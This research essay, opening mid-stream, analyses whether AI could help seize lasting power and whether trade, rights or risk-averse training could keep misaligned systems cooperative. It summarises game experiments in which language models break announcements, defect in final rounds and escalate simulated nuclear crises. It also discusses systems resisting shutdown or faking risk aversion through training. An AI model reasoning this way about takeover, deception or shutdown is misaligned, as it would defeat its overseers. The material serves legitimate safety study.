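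A plotter without hidden control over an army's machines might hack into them. If most of them shared the same software, a few flaws could let the plotter disable some and take over others. A company with vast numbers of robots might instead secretly build its own army. AI could also help with a conventional coup. If an army's officers all relied on one AI adviser, someone who controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

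A plotter would not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But the rest of the army would still matter, because human soldiers who saw a few hundred robots surround parliament might fight back unless they thought resistance was hopeless.

The table above also understates the effect of replacing people with AI, because copies of one model do not decide independently. If a hundred officials each independently have a 5% chance of refusing an illegal order, at least one will almost certainly refuse. If a hundred copies of one model replace them, the copies will probably all refuse or all obey. If the model as a whole has the same 5% chance of refusing, the order is obeyed 95% of the time. A model that almost always refused would be a better safeguard than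 the officials, so much depends on who trains it and who can retrain it.

### A large theft is not lasting power

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). If the FBI is right, the gain is out of reach of ordinary punishment, because no court can arrest a government that controls its own territory. North Korea also has little to lose if foreign companies refuse to deal with it, because most already refuse. In the terms used earlier, its payoff from cooperating, C, is already close to its payoff under punishment, P.

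AI played some part in the theft, but analysts dispute how much it mattered. A Futurism report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the theft is evidence about trust more than skill, because the thieves used access to Binance's systems that the company had given the tool.

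The theft was a very large one-time gain (T), but it did not bring entrenchment (E). At δ = 0.95, $6.3 billion now is worth as much as $315 million a year forever, but having it does not stop anyone from investigating, tightening sanctions or improving security. A successful coup might bring in less in its first year and still be far more dangerous, because it removes the people who could respond. Stolen money can help pay for a coup attempt, for example by buying weapons or bribing officials.

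No test has measured whether an AI system, or an organization run by one, could seize lasting power. AISI has measured break-ins to simulated networks, and METR has measured performance on set tasks. Neither result tells us q, the chance of entrenchment, or how long an offender could keep power. Nobody has tested how banks, armies and rival companies would respond to a real attempt, or how many people AI could replace in a government. The evidence that one-time gains are growing is therefore much stronger than the evidence that lasting gains are achievable.

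### Whether defenders and rivals can keep up

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a copy of its research platform for security mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic gave selected companies, including Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview before any wider release so that they could repair their systems. This protects important infrastructure, but one company decided who could use the model to defend themselves.

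How well this works depends on how long defenders have before attackers get similar models. Most attackers will have to wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and strip of safeguards. AISI found them four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A company that needs five months to repair its systems would have had enough time under the old gap, but might not under the new one.

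The short gap also makes it harder for any one organization to stay ahead. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

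AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There is some evidence that they can. The American standards institute NIST reports that an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. The best closed models had completed it in 6 or 7. AISI has not yet published results for other companies' models on Zero Energy, so we cannot use that test to measure OpenAI's lead over them.

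A lead can stay the same in months while the gap in ability grows. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every 8 months, a six-month lead means handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. If it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate, the same lead means tasks about 3.2 times as long. If it doubled every month, the leader could handle tasks 64 times as long.

One company shows signs of such acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI helps with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust, and rivals can't easily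 tell how far behind they are. Raschka's comparison also covers only public models, and companies often use new models internally for months before releasing them.

A short lead may be enough for a theft, but to turn that lead into lasting power, the leader would have to use it to keep rivals from catching up. Davidson and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their work. Rivals only a few months behind have a strong reason to resist and some means to do so. But when the gap is that narrow, many more organizations can attempt a large theft.

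### What it takes to hold on to power

An organization that seized power with today's AI would still depend on other people afterward. Its data centers would need electricity and replacement chips, and its new subjects would have to keep growing food and repairing power lines. Engineers could shut down the power, and foreign suppliers could stop sending chips. The organization would therefore be less likely to keep its power, which makes a breach less attractive.

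Threats like these restrain an offender only if people are able and willing to carry them out. Engineers may be afraid, or may need the electricity themselves. A foreign supplier may decide that selling to the new government is good business. Citizens also face the coordination problem described earlier.

Robots could eventually remove much of this dependence. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might bring this below $1. They add that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. AI could therefore help a small group seize power before it could help the group keep it.

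A change in how governments are funded could weaken citizens' influence even before robots replace them. In many oil-rich countries, the government relies on oil revenue instead of citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to answer to them. Davidson and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to rely on taxing AI companies. A ruler could then do without the cooperation of many people whose work and taxes had previously paid for the state.

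## Could trade or payment keep a powerful AI system cooperative?

An AI system that could seize power may still do better by not trying. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the system's best way of seizing power with its best alternative, which might be to go on doing the work people give it. Its choice depends on:

- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it values the power it would gain;
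- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way;
- how much it dislikes failing;
- how satisfied it is with the alternative.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie and steal, then live abroad under a new identity. If she likes her job and her life at home, she may turn down the gamble even though she would love to have $10 million.

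The entrenchment condition already contains four of these terms, as q, E, P and C. Dislike of the means is new, and it lowers what success is worth. Each change below raises the chance of success that it would take to tempt a very patient system:

| Change | Ceiling on q* |
|---|---|
| None (C = 3, P = 1, E = 10) | 22% |
| The alternative is better (C = 5) | 44% |
| The system dislikes the means, so success is worth only 6 | 40% |
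| Failure is worse (P = −5) | 53% |
| All three | 91% |

None of these changes requires a system to have perfect values or no chance of success. Carlsmith points out that societies also combine approaches to prevent crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong.

### When success is nearly certain

Much of the older writing on AI risk assumes a system with a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the system could take over very easily and in many different ways. Most of the factors in its decision whether to take over then matter little. It can ignore the consequences of failure because it almost certainly won't fail, and if it dislikes one method, it can choose another. A system that objects to killing, for example, might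 use bribery or persuasion.

If a system were sure to succeed, its choice would depend only on whether it preferred having the world to cooperating. In the last row of the table, success is worth 6 and cooperation 5, so such a system would seize power despite all three changes.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if AI improved extremely fast, the first superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would have such an advantage. But he doubts this is inevitable. Slightly weaker systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and monitor the new one. Rival developers would also have powerful systems. People would then depend on those other systems not to join a takeover or attempt their own, so they would need many systems to prefer cooperation.

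### Why conflict might be the default

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the right to trade to make cooperation more attractive. Their argument concerns misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue goals people don't want them to have. These systems can also anticipate what people will do and have some chance of escaping human control.

The next premise is that the law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so the owner may delete it or retrain it to have different goals. Salib and Goldstein expect owners to do so, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. If the system resists, police and other officials will take the owner's side. The system therefore has reason to disable everyone who might help shut it down, and people have reason to shut it down first.

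Salib and Goldstein model the interaction between humans and a powerful AI system as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, an attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutdown or retraining.

| | People attack | People leave the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The system attacks** | 1,000 each | System 5,000, people 0 |
| **The system leaves people alone** | System 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

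Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Repeated interaction can't help, because an attacker aims to leave nobody able to retaliate.

Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help either, since it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

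Salib and Goldstein also consider a law against deleting AI systems, which would let people exploit a system but not destroy it. Suppose the law moved 1,500 from people to the system when only people act aggressively. The system would then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling, so it would obey. People would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work, because the system would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would be left with less than 3,000. People would also always have an incentive to repeal the law, because it costs them money.

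### Many small trades

Trade can make both sides richer. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own goals. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, to own what they earn, and to sue people who damage them or their property, all of which companies can already do. A court can enforce a vaccine contract, even though it could never enforce a peace treaty with an AI system.

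In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. If both sides expect to trade at least that many times, each expects to gain more from peace than from victory.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If each trade counts 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000. The total therefore depends heavily on how often the two sides trade. With a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, weekly trading is worth about 1,480 and daily trading about 10,400. The total passes 5,000 only if there are at least 176 trades a year.

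The model also ends when one side attacks, although the winner could keep using what it had won. In the original game, the system has 3,000 if both sides leave each other alone and 5,000 if it wins. If the extra 2,000 earned 0.15% per round, it would bring in 3 per round, as much as the trades the system had given up, so the system would stay ahead however long the trading might have lasted.

Fear can cause a war even when peace is worth more than victory, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by waiting. If trade is worth 5,200 in total, the system does better to trade only if it thinks people are at most 17% likely to attack at the outset. If trade is worth 10,000, the system can tolerate a risk of up to 83%.

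Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people can still control AI systems. People would give up profits they could easily keep, which is better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. The rights would also give the systems something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter them.

### Which systems the rights could restrain

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three groups by power. People can control low-power systems with or without rights, so granting rights makes little difference to safety. High-power systems could defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss and would gain nothing from trade, so rights make no difference to safety: "We are dead either way." Their proposal to grant rights is meant for the wide range of moderate-power systems, which might win a war but could also lose it or destroy much of what they wanted.

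A moderate-power AI system could use its earnings to become a high-power one. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would then have delayed the war but made it worse for people, who might have won an earlier one. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems to buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them the rights to privacy and to copy themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped a system escape control, because buying a weapon may do no immediate harm.

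They would also have people invest in defense. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make an attack riskier. People could also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if an AI system tried to take over, which might hurt the system much more than it hurt people.

Like other punishments, these rules work only while people can enforce them. A system that expects to escape control in ten years can trade honestly until then, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do afterward.

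### Would people still have anything to sell?

Trade keeps an AI system cooperative only if the system wants something from people. Salib and Goldstein expect AI eventually to outperform people at every task it values, but argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

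In the same way, an AI system might have so much valuable work for its chips that it would rather pay people to maintain its servers than use the chips to control repair robots. The more it can achieve with each chip, the more it gains by leaving other work to people. This argument fails if the system is short of something people need to live, such as energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would do better to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

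Comparative advantage explains why a lawyer can gain by hiring an accountant even if the lawyer is better at accounting. By the same reasoning, a powerful AI system could gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them. But the lawyer can't take the accountant's house or force her to work for nothing, while the AI system may be able to take people's property or force them to work.

Suppose people do work worth 10 a year to an AI system and it pays them 4, so it gains 6 a year from trade. They also own land and power stations that it could use to produce another 8 a year. If it took these and lost the workers, it would be 2 a year better off. If it could instead force people to keep working for a bare living that cost it 1, conquest would bring it 17 a year, compared with 6 from trade. Because of comparative advantage, people will have something to sell, but it may be worth less to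 the system than everything they own.

War destroys resources, which may still make conquest a bad choice. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gives them more than that. But if the AI system had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% and people only 8%. It would keep the peace only if it got at least 72%, and owning that much might make it even more likely to win a war.

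Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. About twice as many studies of war have linked trade with peace as with conflict. This evidence supports the general idea, but the people in these studies couldn't take everything their trading partners had and then do without those partners.

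Another of their examples shows that valuable trade doesn't always protect the traders. The Portuguese Inquisition took the property of merchants it accused of secretly practicing Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. This made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portugal, but the Inquisition kept the money while the whole country bore the loss. An AI-run organization could have the same incentive if it kept what it seized and others suffered most of the damage to trade.

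### A system that soon has enough

People could keep an AI system cooperative with smaller payments if it wanted less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Under the proposal, people would pay the system for its work and let it spend the money on its own goals, within limits.

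The main example uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the system's wealth in dollars and u measures how good that wealth is from its point of view. However rich the system becomes, u never rises above 1:

| Wealth | Utility |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0 |
| $100 | 0.63 |
| $394 | 0.9806 |
| $1,000 | 0.99995 |
| The whole universe | 1 |

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and otherwise leaves the system with nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5. Suppose also that people offer the system $394 to cooperate, which would give it a utility of 0.9806, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or about 0.5001, so the system takes the offer. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, people could pay in installments of about 10 cents a day.

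A risk-neutral system, which values every dollar equally, would want more than half the universe even if it were certain that people would pay. If it thought payment only 51% likely, it would want at least 98%. People would be very unlikely to pay that much, and the system would have little reason to expect it.

Bounded desires solve part of the problem of very large prizes, because they put a limit on E. In the earlier examples, the ceiling on q* fell to 0.2% when entrenchment was worth 1,000. Here the universe is worth 1 and failure 0, so the ceiling equals the value of cooperating. With a large enough payment, that value approaches the chance that people will pay, however big the universe is. A risk-averse system can therefore be satisfied whenever it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion:

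| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment a risk-averse system needs | Share of the universe a risk-neutral system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | $11 | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 91% |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

People could afford to pay far more than these amounts in case they had misjudged the system. If each copy of a model cared only about its own income, people would have to pay every copy. At 10 cents a day each, a million copies would cost $100,000 a day, which is still very little for the work of a million highly capable systems. Payments this small would also do little to help a system rebel, whereas the systems Salib and Goldstein describe could become rich through trade.

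Making a system more risk-averse can prevent a takeover but encourage petty theft. With 1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of earning $394, because $10 already gives it almost everything it wants. A less risk-averse system, with 0.000001 in the formula, would need about $3.9 million to turn down an even chance of the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that even this could be worth paying for superintelligent work.

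Risk aversion could also make a system fear disaster too much. If it cared only about human welfare, it might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends combining risk aversion with goals such as following instructions and obeying the law.

### When the offer comes too late

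No payment works once a system is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid. A system with a decisive strategic advantage would be in this position. Risk aversion then makes rebellion more attractive, because the system prefers the more certain option.

*Risk-Averse AIs* replies that less powerful systems will probably come first, and people can make deals with those. A system in training can't rule out that an apparent chance to escape is a test. People could pay it to reveal that its goals differ from theirs, or to help make later systems safe. If a piece of safety research would lower the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, the example system would do it for $1.99, while a risk-neutral one would want almost 2% of the universe. The plan works only if the research succeeds before any system is sure of victory.

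### Whether the training would hold

Developers can train a system on small gambles but can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. The system might learn to be careful with $100 but still risk everything for a larger prize. A system that already wanted to take over might also pretend to be risk-averse until training ended.

*Risk-Averse AIs* gives some reasons for hope. Developers can check whether a choice between two gambles fits the formula much more easily than they can judge whether a million lines of code follow their instructions. They can also train a model on prizes below $1,000 and then test it on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical choices with enormous stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that it also carried over to unfamiliar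 situations, in models that are small by current standards (9 to 31 billion parameters). The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation.

Some leading models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured what share of a gamble's average value a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, that share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to 15% at $10 million, and for Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

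These levels are far below what the payment plan requires. With 0.01 in the formula, a system would accept about $69 instead of a 50% chance of $10 million, giving up more than 99.99% of the gamble's average value. Even with 0.000001, it would give up about 86%.

### Whether AI systems would believe the promise

Developers control almost everything a model sees and often test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer of payment is fake. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that developers should actually pay their models and set aside a channel in which they never make false offers. They could also set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AI systems. Small payments help because people can afford to make them repeatedly and so build a record of keeping their word.

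Trade with an AI system depends on people's reputation for keeping promises, which restrains them less when payment comes at the end. Suppose a developer promises to pay a misaligned system for helping to build a fully trustworthy successor. Once the successor exists, the developer no longer needs the old system and gains less by keeping its promise. The developer might still pay because other AI systems are watching, or because a court can force it to. The possibility of court enforcement is an argument for giving AI systems contract rights, even if they need only small sums.

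### What payment is worth to a system with strange goals

A salary is no use to a system that can't buy what it wants. A system that wants to discover prime numbers can spend its income on computing time. But a system might instead want to control how people live for the next million years, or to live in a world without people. Developers would never allow it to spend its wages on either goal, so cooperation would be worth hardly more to it than failure. If C were 1.1, with P = 1 and E = 10 as before, the ceiling on q* would be only about 1%.

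*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying AI systems in money or computing time, which serve many different goals, and asking them what else they would like. It also argues that training a system to be risk-averse about real resources would shape its underlying goals. A system that understood what money could buy would value the first few hundred dollars very highly only if that money got it most of what it wanted. On this view, successful training would rule out a system that cared only about controlling the world. But such a system could give the same answers in training as one that was satisfied with $394, and developers might not be able to tell the two apart until the one that wanted control had a real chance to take over.

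## How do today's AI agents behave when a breach pays?

Nobody can safely offer an AI system a real chance to seize power, so researchers test it with games in which breaking an agreement earns points. The player is usually a language model, which reads the rules and the history of play as text and replies with its next move.

### When other players can respond

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games, and told each model to maximize its own points. In their prisoner's dilemma, C = 2, T = 3, P = 1 and the victim of a breach gets 0. When they played only once, the newer models almost always breached. The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

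| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners also see how a player's past partners behaved | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | New partners see the player's own past games | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% |
| Mediator | Players can let an agreed program choose for them | 70% |
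| Contract | Players agree on binding payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

A score of 0% means that everyone breaches, and 100% means that everyone cooperates. Under repetition and reputation, there was an 80% chance of another round. By the standard condition, a 50% chance is enough to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the models missed much of the gain available from cooperating. Contracts worked best, but they rely on outside enforcement.

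Tewolde and colleagues also tried 70% and 90% chances of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. This made no difference under repetition, which is consistent with the theory because all three values are above 50%. But under reputation, the models cooperated somewhat more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory would predict.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer response to future payoffs. Eight models played a game in which a donor can give up c to give a partner a larger benefit b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. Cooperation can benefit the donor only if others hear of it and the discount factor δ, the weight on future payoffs, is at least c/b. For example, if c is 1 and b is 4, δ must be at least 0.25.

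In the main runs, where δ was 0.99, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, never donated without gossip. When recipients could gossip by posting public messages about donors, the same models donated between 69% and 100% of the time. Cooperation generally rose as Zhu and colleagues raised δ from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially among reasoning models. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate, even with gossip.

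This is good evidence that some models respond to reputation roughly as the theory predicts. But each agent made only four donation decisions per run, so the models were responding more to a description of a long future than to experience of one.

The threat of punishment does not always work on models as it does on people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and could put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. The option of punishing one another raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people play this game, but it slightly lowered them among the agents.

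### Announcing one thing and doing another

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, looked at whether agents plan their breaches. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement and then chose its action.

How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. It broke only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so a player gains little by misleading the others. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that game, but 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to give up some reward or everyone loses.

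In the games where agents broke the most announcements, they had already written the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time. The model writes these plans on request, so they may not reflect what determined its choice.

Breaking an announcement can help the group. In the diner's dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick agents announced that they would order the expensive meal, then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each per round, while the GPT-5.2 agents, which ordered the expensive meal, earned 2.

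Experience made agents more honest in some games and less honest in others. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements at first and more than 30% later, apparently because it learned that others would volunteer.

### When the last round is near

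A breach in the last round of a game is the simplest laboratory version of one that puts the offender out of reach.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid against each other for shares of a resource over ten rounds. In the two-player version, each agent earns 0.5 per round if both bid 0.5, and 0.9 if both bid 0.1. An agent that raises its bid to 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1 earns about 1.2 in that round. The agents settled on low bids, but the prompt had explained the advantage of doing so and told them to punish a rival who exploited them.

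Yao and colleagues also ran a game in which firms choose how much to produce, and estimated how much weight each agent gave to the others' payoffs. In their fitted formula, this weight shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, so it halves by the middle of the game. It drops almost to zero as soon as another player deviates. They built the formula from the agents' moves and written reasoning, and did not test it on new games.

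A larger comparison found big differences in how models behaved near the end of a repeated game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used in the earlier examples. The prompt stated the number of rounds and labeled the options with arbitrary letters.

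| Model | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round of these games and more than half the time up to the ninth, then always breached in the tenth. Someone who had seen only the first nine rounds would have had little warning of this.

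Claude's behavior looks more reassuring, and Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself. It may also not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. The most advanced models played each opponent only once per game, so their percentages are rough. Restraint near the end also seems to depend on the game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested several models on a repeated security dilemma, in which each side's fear of the others can lead to conflict. Cooperation always broke down if the models knew when the game would end.

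A model's record may also be a poor guide to its successor's behavior. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgrades its AI agent keeps the reputation its old agent earned with customers.

### Games that one side can win outright

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets all at once. They can promise anything, and a well-timed betrayal can eliminate a rival or win the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the lowest share of its promises, at 35%, and Kimi K2 the highest, at 51%.

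The models broke promises to join an attack or support another power's units 60% to 78% of the time. They broke promises not to attack 19% to 49% of the time and promises to stay neutral 10% to 30% of the time, but these are easier to keep. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the count included promises that a model merely failed to carry out, and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

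As most models grew stronger, they increasingly rated every other power as an enemy, partly because the rules let a leader win only at the others' expense. Relationships may also restrain a strong player. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 when the powers could not negotiate, but only 0.65 more when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, though Kimi K2 may instead have gained more from negotiating.

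*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied a more direct route to final victory. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Most games ended with one side eliminated.

Claude's honesty varied with the stakes. At low levels of conflict, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once the conflict turned nuclear, 60% to 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced, so a rival who had judged it by its early conduct would have been badly misled.

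GPT-5.2 played differently when the game had a deadline. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, after losing all four without one. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. A rule that simulates accidents then turned the campaign into all-out war, which GPT-5.2 had not chosen.

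The deadline removed the prospect of later punishment, but a side about to lose also had little left to protect, so its payoff from restraint was already close to P. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, because no story was run both with and without a deadline. The crises also had no fixed payoffs, so there was no way to calculate when a breach was worthwhile.

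### When the stakes change

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number should make no difference to a player who cares only about the expected payoff. In the standard condition, (T − C)/(T − P) stays the same, and so does q*. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions in different models.

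*Exploit or conform?* (2026) found less effect from a thousandfold increase. Cooperation mostly stayed about the same, although in one condition it rose from 36% to 69% in the model Muse. Raising only the cost of cooperating had a much larger effect. In another condition, raising it from $1.50 to $4.50 cut cooperation from above 90% to 7% or less in all three models. But the benefit of cooperating was only $3, so the models may have cooperated less simply because the cost exceeded the benefit.

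*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the risk that the winner of a race to develop AI will lose what they gained. In each round, players choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster and brings a larger immediate reward, but makes the winner more likely to suffer that loss. The theory predicts that players will always choose unsafe work if the maximum risk is 10%, and will start with safe work and then copy their opponent if it is 90%. Leading AI models tended toward extreme policies, while people varied more.

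*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the power to take everything left in a shared pool. According to the paper, earlier experiments with language models had not done this. The agent has a formal right to the pool, so the game tests how it uses power it already holds rather than whether it would break a rule to gain power.

None of these experiments varies both how large a gain is and how long it lasts, so they cannot show whether a model that resists a small temptation would also resist a chance to entrench itself.

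### Other explanations for the results

A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be repeating what its training data say about the game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma in that data are one reason their models did best at it. Giving the moves arbitrary labels such as J and F does little to hide the game, because the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are still recognizable.

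An agent's behavior also depends on its instructions. When researchers tell a model to maximize its points, they learn how well it pursues a goal it has been given, which may differ from what it would do unprompted. Changing a single word can even have the opposite of the expected effect. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others "You are selfish". When no payoff in the game was above 1, all five models cooperated more if they had been told they were selfish. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether a result survives such changes before they draw conclusions from it. Its example keeps the ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the agent's persona, the description of the game and the format of the agent's memory.

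A model may also recognize that it is in a test or a game. This could make it behave better, or it could make it behave worse, because betrayal is a legitimate move in Diplomacy and a bluff in a simulated crisis hurts nobody. Models trained to be fair may act fairly whatever the payoffs, as Claude perhaps did in the last round. And an agent can't use its points after the game ends, whereas it could use real power to gain more power.

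### An experiment that would settle more

A better test would use the entrenchment condition directly. The payoffs stay at C = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, with a 90% chance of another period. The agent's partner is a simple program that punishes a failed breach forever, and the agent knows this. The researchers then vary the prize E and the chance of success q separately, and find the value of q at which the agent breaches half the time. An agent that follows the payoffs should switch at q*:

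| E | q* if entrenchment is permanent | q* with a 10% chance of losing power each period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 84% |
| 10 | 20% | 38% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 18% |
| 40 | 4.6% | 8.7% |

The second column lets us separate the size of the prize from its permanence. A prize of 10 with a 10% chance of loss is worth as much as a permanent prize of about 5.7, so the agent should switch at 38% in both cases. If it breached more readily for the permanent prize, it would give permanence more weight than the payoffs justify.

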